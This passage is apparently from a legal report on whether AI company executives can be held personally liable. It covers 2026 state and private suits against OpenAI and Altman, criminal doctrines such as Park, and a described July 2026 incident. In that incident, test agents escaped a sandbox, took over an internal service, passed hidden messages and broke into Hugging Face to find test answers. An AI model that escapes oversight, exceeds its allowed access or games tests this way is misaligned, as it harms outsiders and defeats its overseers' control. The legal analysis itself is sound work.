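Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on October 23, 2026. The Texas case shares some wording and an outside lawyer, Ashley Keller, with Florida's, but it is narrower. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026) lists only two counts, one under the state's deceptive-practices law and the other under a law protecting children online. Because Texas did not sue for negligence, it does not have to prove that Altman's decisions caused a particular death.

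Texas law also fairly clearly holds people responsible for false statements they make at work. In *Miller v. Keyser* (2002), the Texas Supreme Court held that a home builder's sales agent could be personally liable under the state's deceptive-practices law for misrepresentations he made to buyers on the company's behalf. Texas's case against Altman should therefore be strongest where the state can quote him making a misleading claim about ChatGPT, and weaker where it relies on the company's advertising.

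Texas wants civil penalties and a ban on releasing new models to Texans until a court-approved evaluator has cleared them. An injunction that names Altman could bind him even if he left OpenAI, which may be one reason to sue him even though the company can afford to pay the penalties. In *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, Smalley (2026) calls the attempt to hold him personally liable unusual. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company works with experts to reduce risks and wants safety policies that apply to the whole industry, but did not address Altman's personal liability.

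The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, was running for the U.S. Senate when he sued. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI, was helping to fund Paxton's campaign. This is a reason to wait for the evidence, though it does not make the allegations false.

Eight other states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes these as suits against the company, so Texas's is the only one of the nine state suits filed that month known to name an individual. California's suit against OpenAI does not name one either.

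Advocacy groups also chose not to name executives when they sued five AI developers in November under California's unfair-competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists seven defendants, all of them companies. The groups want an injunction, not damages. An injunction against a company normally also binds officers who know about it, so the groups would have gained little by suing executives too.

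In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in federal court in San Francisco over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge that February, in which the attacker killed eight people and then herself. In June 2025, OpenAI's safety team had flagged her conversations about gun violence, but the company did not tell the police. Citing whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, the complaint alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026).

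This allegation, unlike the one about GPT-4o, concerns a warning about an identifiable user after the model's release. Under *Frances T.*, the province could argue that Altman took part in the decision not to call the police or that he ignored a hazard he could have reduced. It would still have to prove that he was involved, that OpenAI had a duty to warn and that the police would have prevented the attack.

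### The private suits

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with their son and offered to draft his suicide note, and that Altman had rushed GPT-4o to market over the objections of safety staff. Florida makes very similar allegations about the launch.

Seven more suits followed on a single day in November 2025, filed on behalf of teenagers and adults (MLex, *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts*, 2025). The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative. Their legal theories include wrongful death, product liability and negligence. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib.

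California has combined many of these cases in one proceeding in San Francisco. A ruling there on whether the plaintiffs have adequately alleged Altman's participation could affect many families, and states would probably cite it.

An earlier case came close to testing founders' liability. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide following months of conversations with its chatbots. She also sued Google and Character Technologies' founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Both had worked at Google, and the complaint alleged that they left to release technology Google considered too risky to launch. If true, that would help show that the founders knew of the danger and personally chose to go ahead.

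In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims against the company to proceed in May 2025. The founders had objected that the court lacked jurisdiction over them. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had decided whether the founders were personally liable.

### How an executive can answer

An executive can argue that any duty to users belongs to the company. *Frances T.* mostly defeats this argument in California when the executive helped create the danger, but other states are more protective, particularly of executives who merely failed to act. The Delaware ruling, for example, held that an officer is not liable for simply knowing of a tort. OpenAI also disputes that the company itself owed a duty. In a suit by the widow of a man killed at Florida State University, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman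 planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the company owed the victims no duty, a claim that Altman took part in its negligence would normally fail too.

Causation is a harder problem for plaintiffs. A user's suicide or crime comes between the model's answer and the injury, and courts often treat such an act as the legal cause of the harm unless it was foreseeable. OpenAI answered the Raine suit by arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In *Frances T.*, a criminal's intervention did not end the claim, because crime was the risk that better lighting would have reduced. Plaintiffs can similarly argue that suicide is foreseeable when a chatbot encourages suicidal users.

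A plaintiff suing an executive must connect the injury to that person's decision as well as to the product. If GPT-4o would have been released unchanged after three more months of testing, then Altman's refusal to allow that testing did not cause the deaths, even if the model did.

Outside California, where Altman lives, his best defense may be that the court lacks jurisdiction over him. Courts consider each defendant's own connections to the state, so OpenAI's millions of users in Florida do not automatically give a Florida court jurisdiction over its chief executive. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), a suit over a sexual assault at a 7-Eleven store, the Florida Supreme Court held that the state's courts had no jurisdiction over the chief executive of the store's parent company. He lived in Texas and had acted there for the company. The court indicated that this protection might not extend to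 officers who commit fraud or other intentional misconduct.

This exception may explain why Florida emphasizes its allegation that Altman acted willfully. It is also awkward for the state because the fraud count does not name him as a defendant, although the deceptive practices count does. Plaintiffs who sue in San Francisco, as British Columbia and the Raine family did, avoid the problem.

Free speech is the broadest defense, since it could defeat claims against both the company and its leaders. OpenAI has raised the First Amendment in the Florida State University case, and the widow suing it replied that the defense cannot shield the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The judge in *Garcia* said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, but an appeals court might disagree. Even a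 ruling that chatbot output is fully protected would leave some claims against an executive intact, because the Constitution does not protect false advertising and a decision to shorten safety tests is not speech.

### Why the chief executive is more exposed than an outside director

Suppose an AI company's chief executive approves a launch over the testers' objections, and the board hears about it at its next quarterly meeting. An injured user could claim that the chief executive authorized the release, knew about the objections and could have delayed it. None of this applies to an outside director. The chief executive has probably also promoted the model in public, which could support a deception claim.

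Anthropic's October 2024 policy left the release decision to managers. Under a policy like that, the board receives a report on a release but does not authorize it. A director who was told that testing had gone well could also argue that it was reasonable to rely on management.

Directors are more exposed to personal liability when they can delay individual releases, as the members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can. If those members learned that a model encouraged suicide and let the release go ahead, an injured user could argue that they had authorized it or had ignored a hazard under their control. Such a committee helps directors defend themselves against stockholders, who would have to prove bad faith. But its powers and records could help an injured user in California prove that the directors participated, and negligence would be enough to hold them liable.

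## Can an executive be convicted without having known of the danger?

A court can convict an executive who did not know of the danger, but only under certain statutes, mostly about food, drugs, medical devices and pollution. None of them covers the release of a general AI model. To charge an AI company's leaders over a release, a prosecutor would usually have to rely on ordinary crimes such as manslaughter and fraud, which require a guiltier state of mind than the negligence that can be enough in a civil suit.

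### Rodents in Acme's warehouses

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 stores and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971, inspectors found droppings along the walls of its Baltimore warehouse and a hole chewed in a bale of Jell-O. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. Conditions had improved by March, but some of the food was still contaminated.

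The government charged Acme and Park with five violations of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial. He testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates". He said that after the second letter, the company's vice president for legal affairs had told him that the head of the Baltimore division was already dealing with the problem, and that he did not think he could have done anything more useful. On cross-examination he admitted that mostly the same people handled sanitation in both cities, and that as chief executive he was responsible for any result in the company.

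The trial judge told the jury that Park could be guilty even if he "did not consciously do wrong" and took no personal part, as long as he had "a responsible relation to the situation". Being president was not enough by itself. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 on each.

An appeals court overturned the conviction because the judge had not told the jury to look for any wrongful act by Park. The Supreme Court restored it by six votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the Act requires responsible officers to find and correct violations and, above all, to take measures to prevent them. Park was entitled to delegate sanitation to others, but the Philadelphia letter hurt his defense because it had given him reason to doubt them before anyone inspected Baltimore.

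Justice Potter Stewart agreed with much of Burger's opinion, which he read as requiring at least negligence, but he dissented because nobody had explained that standard to the jury. He thought the instruction amounted to telling jurors to find Park guilty if they thought he was guilty. Park's fines were trivial, but Stewart pointed out that the same statute allowed a year in prison for a first offense and three years for a second.

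### The drug case behind *Park*

Burger built on the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. The government prosecuted him and the company over two shipments of misbranded drugs and one of an adulterated drug. The jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree about the company. There was no evidence that he had known about the shipments.

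The Court upheld his conviction five to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that consumers cannot protect themselves from bad drugs, so Congress had put the risk on people who at least have a chance to find out what they are selling. He declined to list which employees were responsible enough to be guilty, and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, writing that "guilt is personal". He thought Congress had to say so clearly before a court could punish an officer who neither took part in a violation nor knew of it.

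In *Dotterweich*, the Supreme Court held that an officer could be prosecuted under the Act, but said little about what the officer had to have done wrong. In *Park*, it defined the wrong as failing to use one's authority to prevent or correct the violation.

### What the prosecution must prove

Lawyers call the resulting rule the responsible corporate officer doctrine, or the *Park* doctrine. In its original form, it has four elements:

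- A public-welfare statute, which protects the public from dangerous goods or activities and does not require proof of knowledge.
- A violation of that statute, such as a shipment of contaminated food.
- A responsible relation to the violation, meaning that the officer's position included authority over the activity that caused it.
- The power to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, which the officer failed to use.

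An officer can defend against the charge by claiming to have been powerless to prevent the violation. The officer must first produce some evidence of this, and the prosecution must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the officer did have the power. The defense is narrow. In a 1976 case about a food warehouse in Hawaii where birds had been getting at the rice, a company officer argued that he had been waiting for materials to build a wire cage around it. A federal appeals court rejected the argument because he could have thought of the cage earlier. Burger reasoned similarly about Acme that even if no president could watch over 874 stores every day, he might still be able to keep 16 warehouses clean.

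If a statute of this kind applied to AI models, a chief executive could not avoid conviction by showing that no known technique would remove a model's dangerous capability, because the company could have chosen not to release the model. A head of safety who objected to the release and had no authority to stop it would have a much better defense. Most outside directors would also be hard to convict, since they do not supervise daily operations.

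### Prison for the DeCosters

Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the facts of the case in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016). Starting in 2006, the company's hens and barns tested positive for salmonella increasingly often, but the company tested its eggs only once before July 2010. An estimated 56,000 Americans fell ill in 2010 after eating contaminated eggs. Inspectors found rodents in the laying areas and, in one building, manure piled to the rafters. Employees had also bribed a federal inspector and falsified safety records.

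The DeCosters pleaded guilty to misdemeanors as responsible corporate officers. They said they had not known the eggs were contaminated, and the government agreed that it had found nobody at the company who did. The trial judge sentenced each of them to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. They appealed, arguing that the Constitution did not allow a prison sentence for an offense that required no guilty mind. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting them, which noted that the Supreme Court had so far allowed only fines for misdemeanors of this kind, according to the Chamber's *United States v. DeCoster* page.

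The appeals court upheld the sentences by two votes to one, and each judge wrote separately. Judge Diana Murphy reasoned that the law punished the DeCosters for their own failure to prevent the violation, not for what their employees did, and that three months was short enough to be constitutional without proof of knowledge. She also agreed with the trial judge that they had been negligent. Judge Raymond Gruender voted with her only because of that negligence. He thought that imprisoning officers merely for their position would raise serious constitutional doubts, and read *Park* as requiring negligence in every such case. Judge Arlen Beam dissented. He thought a prison sentence required a guilty mind, and noted that neither Park nor Dotterweich had gone to prison.

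The ruling therefore leaves open what would happen to an executive who took reasonable care and still failed to prevent a violation. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### Purdue and the polluters

The doctrine's most famous use in the drug industry came in 2007. The Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty to a felony for marketing the painkiller OxyContin as less addictive than other opioids, with intent to defraud or mislead. Its president, its chief lawyer and its former chief medical officer pleaded guilty to misdemeanors as responsible officers, without admitting that they had known of the false marketing. The three executives paid a total of $34.5 million and received probation and community service. The judge did not think prison was appropriate without proof that they had known.

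Because of the convictions, the government also barred the three men for 12 years from taking part in federal health programs, which made it very difficult for them to work in the industry. In 2012 a federal appeals court agreed that the government could exclude them, but ordered it to explain why the exclusion was so long.

Congress has since written the idea into the criminal provisions of the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act, which cover "any responsible corporate officer". In *United States v. Iverson* (1998), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a chemical company's president whose employees had dumped wastewater into the sewers. The court held that an officer with authority to control the discharge could be responsible without using that authority.

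The doctrine can bring an officer within reach of these statutes, but prosecutors must still prove the state of mind each one requires. A misdemeanor under the Clean Water Act requires negligence, and the more serious offenses require knowledge. In 2014, a leak from a Freedom Industries storage tank contaminated the drinking water of about 300,000 people in West Virginia, and the company's president received 30 days in prison after admitting to negligent pollution. Under a hazardous-waste law that requires knowledge, another appeals court ruled in 1991 that a president's responsible position could not replace proof that he knew.

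### Why releasing a general AI model is different

The responsible corporate officer doctrine applies only to crimes created by statute. The Supreme Court has held since 1812 that federal judges cannot create crimes, so a court could not extend the food and drug law to chatbots just because they, like food and drugs, can hurt the public.

No law on frontier AI creates an offense of this kind. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on civil penalties against companies. Suppose a chief executive delegates safety testing to a trusted team, is warned that the team missed a serious flaw in one model, and lets the same people clear the next one. The executive's conduct closely resembles Park's, but it does not violate a comparable statute.

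Even a new AI crime might require knowledge, since courts normally read that requirement into criminal statutes. Beam relied on *Staples v. United States* (1994), in which the Supreme Court held that a man could not be convicted of having an unregistered machine gun unless he knew it could fire automatically. Food and drug laws are among the exceptions. A legislature that wanted to treat AI models the same way would be wise to say so explicitly.

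It would also have to define the violation. A laboratory can test an egg for salmonella, and an inspector can recognize rat droppings, but there is no equally settled test for when a model is too dangerous to release.

### AI sold as a medical device

The main exception may be AI with a medical purpose. The provision that Park violated applies to "a food, drug, device, or cosmetic", and a device can be software. Whether a product counts as a device depends largely on its intended use. An AI system sold to find tumors in scans is normally a medical device, and a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression probably is too. A general chatbot does not become a medical device merely because many people ask it about their symptoms.

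If a company sold such a product without a required FDA authorization, or with misleading instructions, an officer with the power to stop the sale could face the same misdemeanor charge as Park. Four executives at Synthes, a maker of conventional devices, pleaded guilty to that charge as responsible officers after the company promoted a bone cement for unapproved use in spinal operations and three patients died. In 2011 they received prison sentences of up to nine months.

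The exception is limited. In 2016 Congress exempted some software, including programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle and certain tools whose recommendations doctors can check for themselves. A developer can also try to stay outside the exception by making no medical claims. When OpenAI introduced a health feature for ChatGPT in January 2026, it said the feature was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Such a statement helps, but it might not protect a company that advertised its product for those uses.

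Executives at companies that build medical products on someone else's model are probably most at risk, because they choose the product's medical purpose. The model's developer may sell the same system to banks and schools.

### Reckless manslaughter

For other models, the most serious realistic charge after a death would be manslaughter. Homicide is mostly a matter of state law, and the states define it differently. In New York, second-degree manslaughter carries up to 15 years in prison and requires recklessness, so the defendant must have known of the risk of death. In California, involuntary manslaughter can rest on criminal negligence, which is far worse than ordinary carelessness but does not always require that the defendant saw the danger.

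In the earlier example, leaders released a model after reading a report that it could help attackers shut down hospital computers. Their careful study of the report would help them defend a stockholder suit, but in a manslaughter trial it would help prove that they were aware of the risk. The prosecution would still have to show that the risk was substantial and that the leaders had no adequate reason to take it. The defense would point to the safeguards, the model's benefits and the availability of similar models elsewhere.

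Proving that the release caused the deaths would be just as hard, because the attacker acted deliberately. Other people can sometimes still be convicted in such cases. In 2024, Michigan juries convicted both parents of a teenage school shooter of involuntary manslaughter, after hearing that they had given him access to a gun and ignored signs of his distress. But the parents knew the person who was dangerous, while an AI executive usually knows only that someone among millions of users might be.

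A warning about a particular user would narrow that gap. British Columbia alleges in its civil suit that OpenAI's leaders overruled staff who wanted to alert the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. That allegation is unproven, and failing to act is normally a crime only if the person had a legal duty to act.

Prosecutors have rarely brought homicide charges over a product's design. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three young women died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire in a rear-end collision. The state charged the company but none of its executives, and a jury acquitted Ford in 1980.

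### Fraud

Fraud would often be easier to prove, because the crime is lying, whether or not the model injures anyone. Federal wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, requires an intent to defraud and a scheme to obtain money or property through false statements that matter to the victim. A chief executive who tells business customers that a model passed a safety test, knowing that it failed, could be charged. A chief executive who honestly believed an inaccurate report from the safety team would not commit fraud by repeating it.

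An executive who never confirmed a danger can sometimes still be convicted, because courts treat willful blindness as knowledge. A person is willfully blind if they believe that a fact is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. This rule could cover a chief executive who suspected that a model had failed its safety tests and told the testers not to send the results, but not one who was merely too busy to read them.

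Fraud sentences can be far longer than those under the *Park* doctrine. Stewart Parnell, the head of the Peanut Corporation of America, received 28 years in 2015 for knowingly shipping contaminated peanut products with false safety certificates. Health officials linked the resulting outbreak to nine deaths. But fraud law protects the people who were cheated, and they may not be the people in physical danger. In 2022, a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the counts of defrauding patients.

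If the product were a general AI model, prosecutors could not fall back on a misdemeanor charge under the food and drug law, as they did after the Blue Bell listeria outbreak. They had charged the company's former president, Paul Kruse, with fraud, alleging that he had tried to hide the contamination from customers. The jury could not agree on a verdict in 2022, and the next year he pleaded guilty to the misdemeanor and paid a $100,000 fine.

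After an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine, a jury convicted the former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to willfully violate mine-safety rules, but acquitted him of making false statements to regulators and investors. He served a year in prison. Even the conspiracy charge depended on detailed safety rules of a kind that does not yet exist for releasing AI models.

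### The criminal investigations so far

In April 2026, before filing its civil suit, Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports the state's accusation that ChatGPT gave the suspect tactical advice about weapons, timing and location. OpenAI's spokeswoman called the shooting a tragedy but said the company was not responsible for it, according to Fortune (2026).

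*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) bases the state's theory on a Florida law that treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as equally responsible for it. This theory does not depend on the *Park* doctrine. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing murder charges. Aiding a crime in Florida normally requires an intention that someone commit it. Because ChatGPT is not a person, prosecutors would have to show that a human being had that intention, and Florida has not publicly identified anyone at OpenAI who knew what the suspect planned.

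The announcement was about the company's criminal responsibility, not any individual's. However, the state also subpoenaed charts showing OpenAI's executives and directors on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. These could help investigators work out who was in charge of the relevant policies. In late September, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) still described criminal charges only as a possibility. Earlier that month, Uthmeier had said he would seek new criminal penalties for companies whose AI aids or abets crimes (WFSU News, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026), which may mean he doubts that existing law is enough.

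In May 2026 the Paris prosecutor asked judges to place two individuals, Elon Musk and former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino, under formal investigation, along with xAI and two related companies (Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026)). The inquiry began with the alleged abuse of algorithms on X and grew to include sexual deepfakes made with Grok and suspected complicity in distributing child pornography. Musk denied the original accusations in July 2025 and called the investigation politically motivated. He did not appear for questioning in April 2026.

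In French procedure, formal investigation comes before any decision to hold a trial. The judges had apparently not acted by late August, when, according to Noude (2026) in *Elon Musk*, the head of the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime section was calling for the same step in a forthcoming book. Complicity in French law requires knowing assistance, so prosecutors would need evidence of what each person knew about Grok's output.

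### The 2025 executive order

Federal policy has moved away from prosecuting people who did not know they were breaking a rule. On May 9, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Fighting Overcriminalization in Regulations". It describes strict-liability regulatory crimes as "generally disfavored" and tells agencies to consider civil enforcement first. It reserves prosecution mainly for people who know what a regulation requires and choose not to comply. Agencies must also list the regulations that carry criminal penalties and the state of mind each requires for conviction.

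The order changes how agencies and prosecutors use their discretion, but it does not amend any statute or overrule *Park*. It is aimed at crimes created by regulations, so it applies less clearly when Congress itself defined the offense, as with adulterated food. A later president can revoke it, and it does not bind state prosecutors. For now, though, it makes federal prosecutors less likely to charge an executive who did not know of a violation, even where the *Park* doctrine applies.

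### Should punishment require knowledge?

Frankfurter argued that a drug factory's managers should bear the risk, even if they did not know of the danger, because they can inspect the factory and consumers cannot. This argument fits AI well, because users cannot examine a model's training or see its safety test results, while executives decide how much testing to pay for. He also worried that if the law could punish only companies, an unscrupulous business would treat fines as a license fee.

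Another argument against requiring proof of knowledge is that the requirement rewards executives for being uninformed. In a large company, bad news often stops several levels below the chief executive, sometimes because employees know that the chief executive does not want to hear it. In a 1943 case about bad eggs, which the Eighth Circuit later cited, a federal appeals court similarly thought that requiring proof of guilty knowledge might make the food law impossible to enforce.

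One objection to convicting executives who didn't know of the danger is that a criminal conviction is supposed to mean that someone did something blameworthy. The same violation can happen under a careful executive or a careless one, and a rule that ignores the difference gives the careful one less credit for trying. The rule also gives prosecutors a great deal of power. A popular chatbot produces so many answers that some will be harmful however well its developer tests it. If each harmful answer were an offense, prosecutors would have to choose which executives to charge.

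Prosecutors rarely seem to charge executives who had no warning. Park had the letter about Philadelphia, and the DeCosters had years of positive tests. In its guidance on these cases, the FDA tells staff to consider whether the violation was obvious and whether the officer ignored earlier warnings. Gruender's negligence standard would probably still have allowed both convictions, while protecting an executive who took reasonable care.

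That standard looks better suited to AI than liability without fault. The DeCosters had already eliminated salmonella at their farms in Maine by following consultants' advice, so it was fair to ask why they had not done the same in Iowa. AI developers have no comparably reliable way to make a powerful model safe. Punishing an executive for every serious failure, however careful the executive had been, would come close to punishing the decision to release such a model. A legislature might reasonably want to punish the release of the most dangerous models, but it could do so more fairly by specifying in advance which ones a company must not release.

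## Would the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's test agents expose its leaders?

Based on what is publicly known, the escape would probably not make OpenAI's directors or executives personally liable. Warnings reached staff and some managers before the worst of the incident, but there is no public evidence that any reached the board or the chief executive in time. The escape also happened while OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves), not through a release, and most of the damage came from an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to sell. The incident is still the best available case for testing the liability rules, because OpenAI has published an unusually detailed timeline.

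### What OpenAI admits

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing how well its models could break into vulnerable software. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Without any human telling them to, agents got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and copied some private code and data.

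For personal liability, what matters most is who noticed what. According to OpenAI:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training used an internal service to leave one another messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal team |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network | On-call responders, who advised that the test did not have to stop |
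| July 5–7 | Staff found that agents had taken control of the internal service, rebuilt it and resumed testing | Responders and their leaders, who did not grasp the significance of the messages |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | Executives, who received regular reports during the response |

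OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the incident "should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in passing on early warnings contributed to it. The company had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but used it only on many other training runs and not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It made that estimate in late August, after improving the software, so the estimate does not prove that the July version would have done as well.

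OpenAI and California differ on how OpenAI discovered its loss of control. California says that OpenAI claims to have learned of it only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI says it read Hugging Face's public announcement of July 16 and contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. By OpenAI's account, its own alert came on July 19, and the two companies made the connection on July 20 by comparing stolen credentials. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had by then gone to the police without knowing who the attacker was. In both accounts, OpenAI knew that Hugging Face had been attacked before it knew that its own agents were responsible.

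### What California alleges

California sued on November 16, 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws. OpenAI blames a rare combination of events, including test problems that seemed impossible to solve and previously unknown flaws in outside software. California's argument is stronger for July than it would have been for May, because by July agents had already reached the internet once and taken over an internal service.

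The complaint also says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The California Attorney General's Office press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), says "at least 80", according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The number is the state's account of what OpenAI disclosed, and it alone does not show how serious the other incidents were or who in the company heard about them. California accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide those details.

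California makes two claims. The first is under its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight when it did not, and that it failed to carry out the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The second claim is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the whole community relies on. The state argues that OpenAI's testing threatens any computer connected to the internet.

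California wants an injunction, the return of wrongful gains, an end to the alleged nuisance, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Together, the two OpenAI defendants would owe at most $400,000 if a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, but up to about $88 million if it treated each hostile action in the Hugging Face attack as one (roughly 17,600 by California's count).

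### Why the "Does" matter

The defendants are OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and "Does 1–100", which are placeholders. California procedure lets a plaintiff add a defendant later if it did not initially know the person's name or the facts that make them liable. A court can then treat the claim as if it had been in the original complaint. An executive could therefore still become a defendant, but California lawyers routinely include Does, so their presence is not a sign that the state plans to add an executive.

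The California Attorney General's Office sometimes sues individuals. Its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against the Gatalog Foundation under the same unfair-competition statute and two others, names three people, two organizations and 100 Does. Florida named Sam Altman in its suit against OpenAI.

California likely left individuals out this time partly because it does not yet know who decided what. It served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 30 and says it has received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) describes this alleged obstruction as central to the suit. If the court orders OpenAI to hand over internal records, they may show which executives, if any, took part. Until California names someone, no judge in the case has to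 rule on personal liability.

### The nonprofits' suit

Four days earlier, on November 12, four nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX over the same incident and several others. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* says the suit aims to block the companies' development of AI models. California objects to how one company tested its models, while the nonprofits argue that none of the five can reliably control what it is building.

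The nonprofits rely on the Unfair Competition Law alone, and as private plaintiffs they can't collect civil penalties under it. Unlike the state, they must also show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter an unfair practice.

The complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups names no executives as defendants, but it could still matter to them. It quotes the companies' leaders at length, including Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Such statements show general concern about AI, but they don't show knowledge of the danger in a particular model.

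### What OpenAI's board would have had to know

A stockholder who claimed that OpenAI's directors had no system for overseeing safety would have to explain why the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that assesses the most capable models and advises management, did not amount to one. The stockholder's best argument is that the system had a gap. The committee's clearest power is to delay releases, so it might never have reviewed this model, which nobody planned to release. Boeing's oversight had a similar gap, because its audit committee handled risk but not airplane safety.

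That argument would probably fail unless the committee's records showed that it never considered internal testing. In the SolarWinds case, having a committee was enough to defeat the claim, even though the committee had done very little.

A red-flags claim has a different weakness. In a newsletter quoted by The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote that OpenAI "disregarded red flags". He meant the company. In a stockholder suit, the warning has to have reached the directors, and the known warnings of May, June and early July seem to have stopped well below them. The stockholder would need to find out:

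- what the committee received between late May and July 11
- whether anyone told it that the monitoring software did not cover these tests
- whether directors had asked about the security of internal testing, and what answer they got

The stockholder would also need a violation of law, and the best candidate is a violation of SB 53. If the Preparedness Framework is the document SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow, the alleged failure to monitor could be a violation. But the directors would have to have known about it.

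OpenAI's directors are in a much weaker position for anything that happened after July 20. They now know that the company's agents can escape and attack outsiders, much as Boeing's directors knew about the first crash. A second serious escape from similar causes would raise questions about what they did after the first. So far they can point out that OpenAI shut down the model, brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, let two outside research groups investigate the agents' behavior, and required monitoring of all similar tests. McDonald's directors won dismissal with a similar response.

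The later decisions to resume work deserve more attention than the original tests. According to California, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on September 25 and ended it on October 1. Approving the restart after reading evidence that the new controls worked would be an ordinary business judgment, but if directors approved it after reading that the controls were still failing, a plaintiff would have the start of a case.

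### Could stockholders sue an officer instead?

Gross negligence can be enough to make an officer liable. The most exposed officer would be one who knew that agents had reached the internet in May and still let testing restart in July without the monitoring software. The on-call staff who let the June test continue are unlikely to be officers, and OpenAI's report does not name whoever approved the restart.

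A stockholder probably could not get the internal messages about the problem from the team that noticed it in May. The stockholder would also have to get past the board before suing an officer on the company's behalf. The company's loss would consist of penalties, legal costs and delayed research, and OpenAI says the delay has been expensive.

### Hugging Face as a plaintiff

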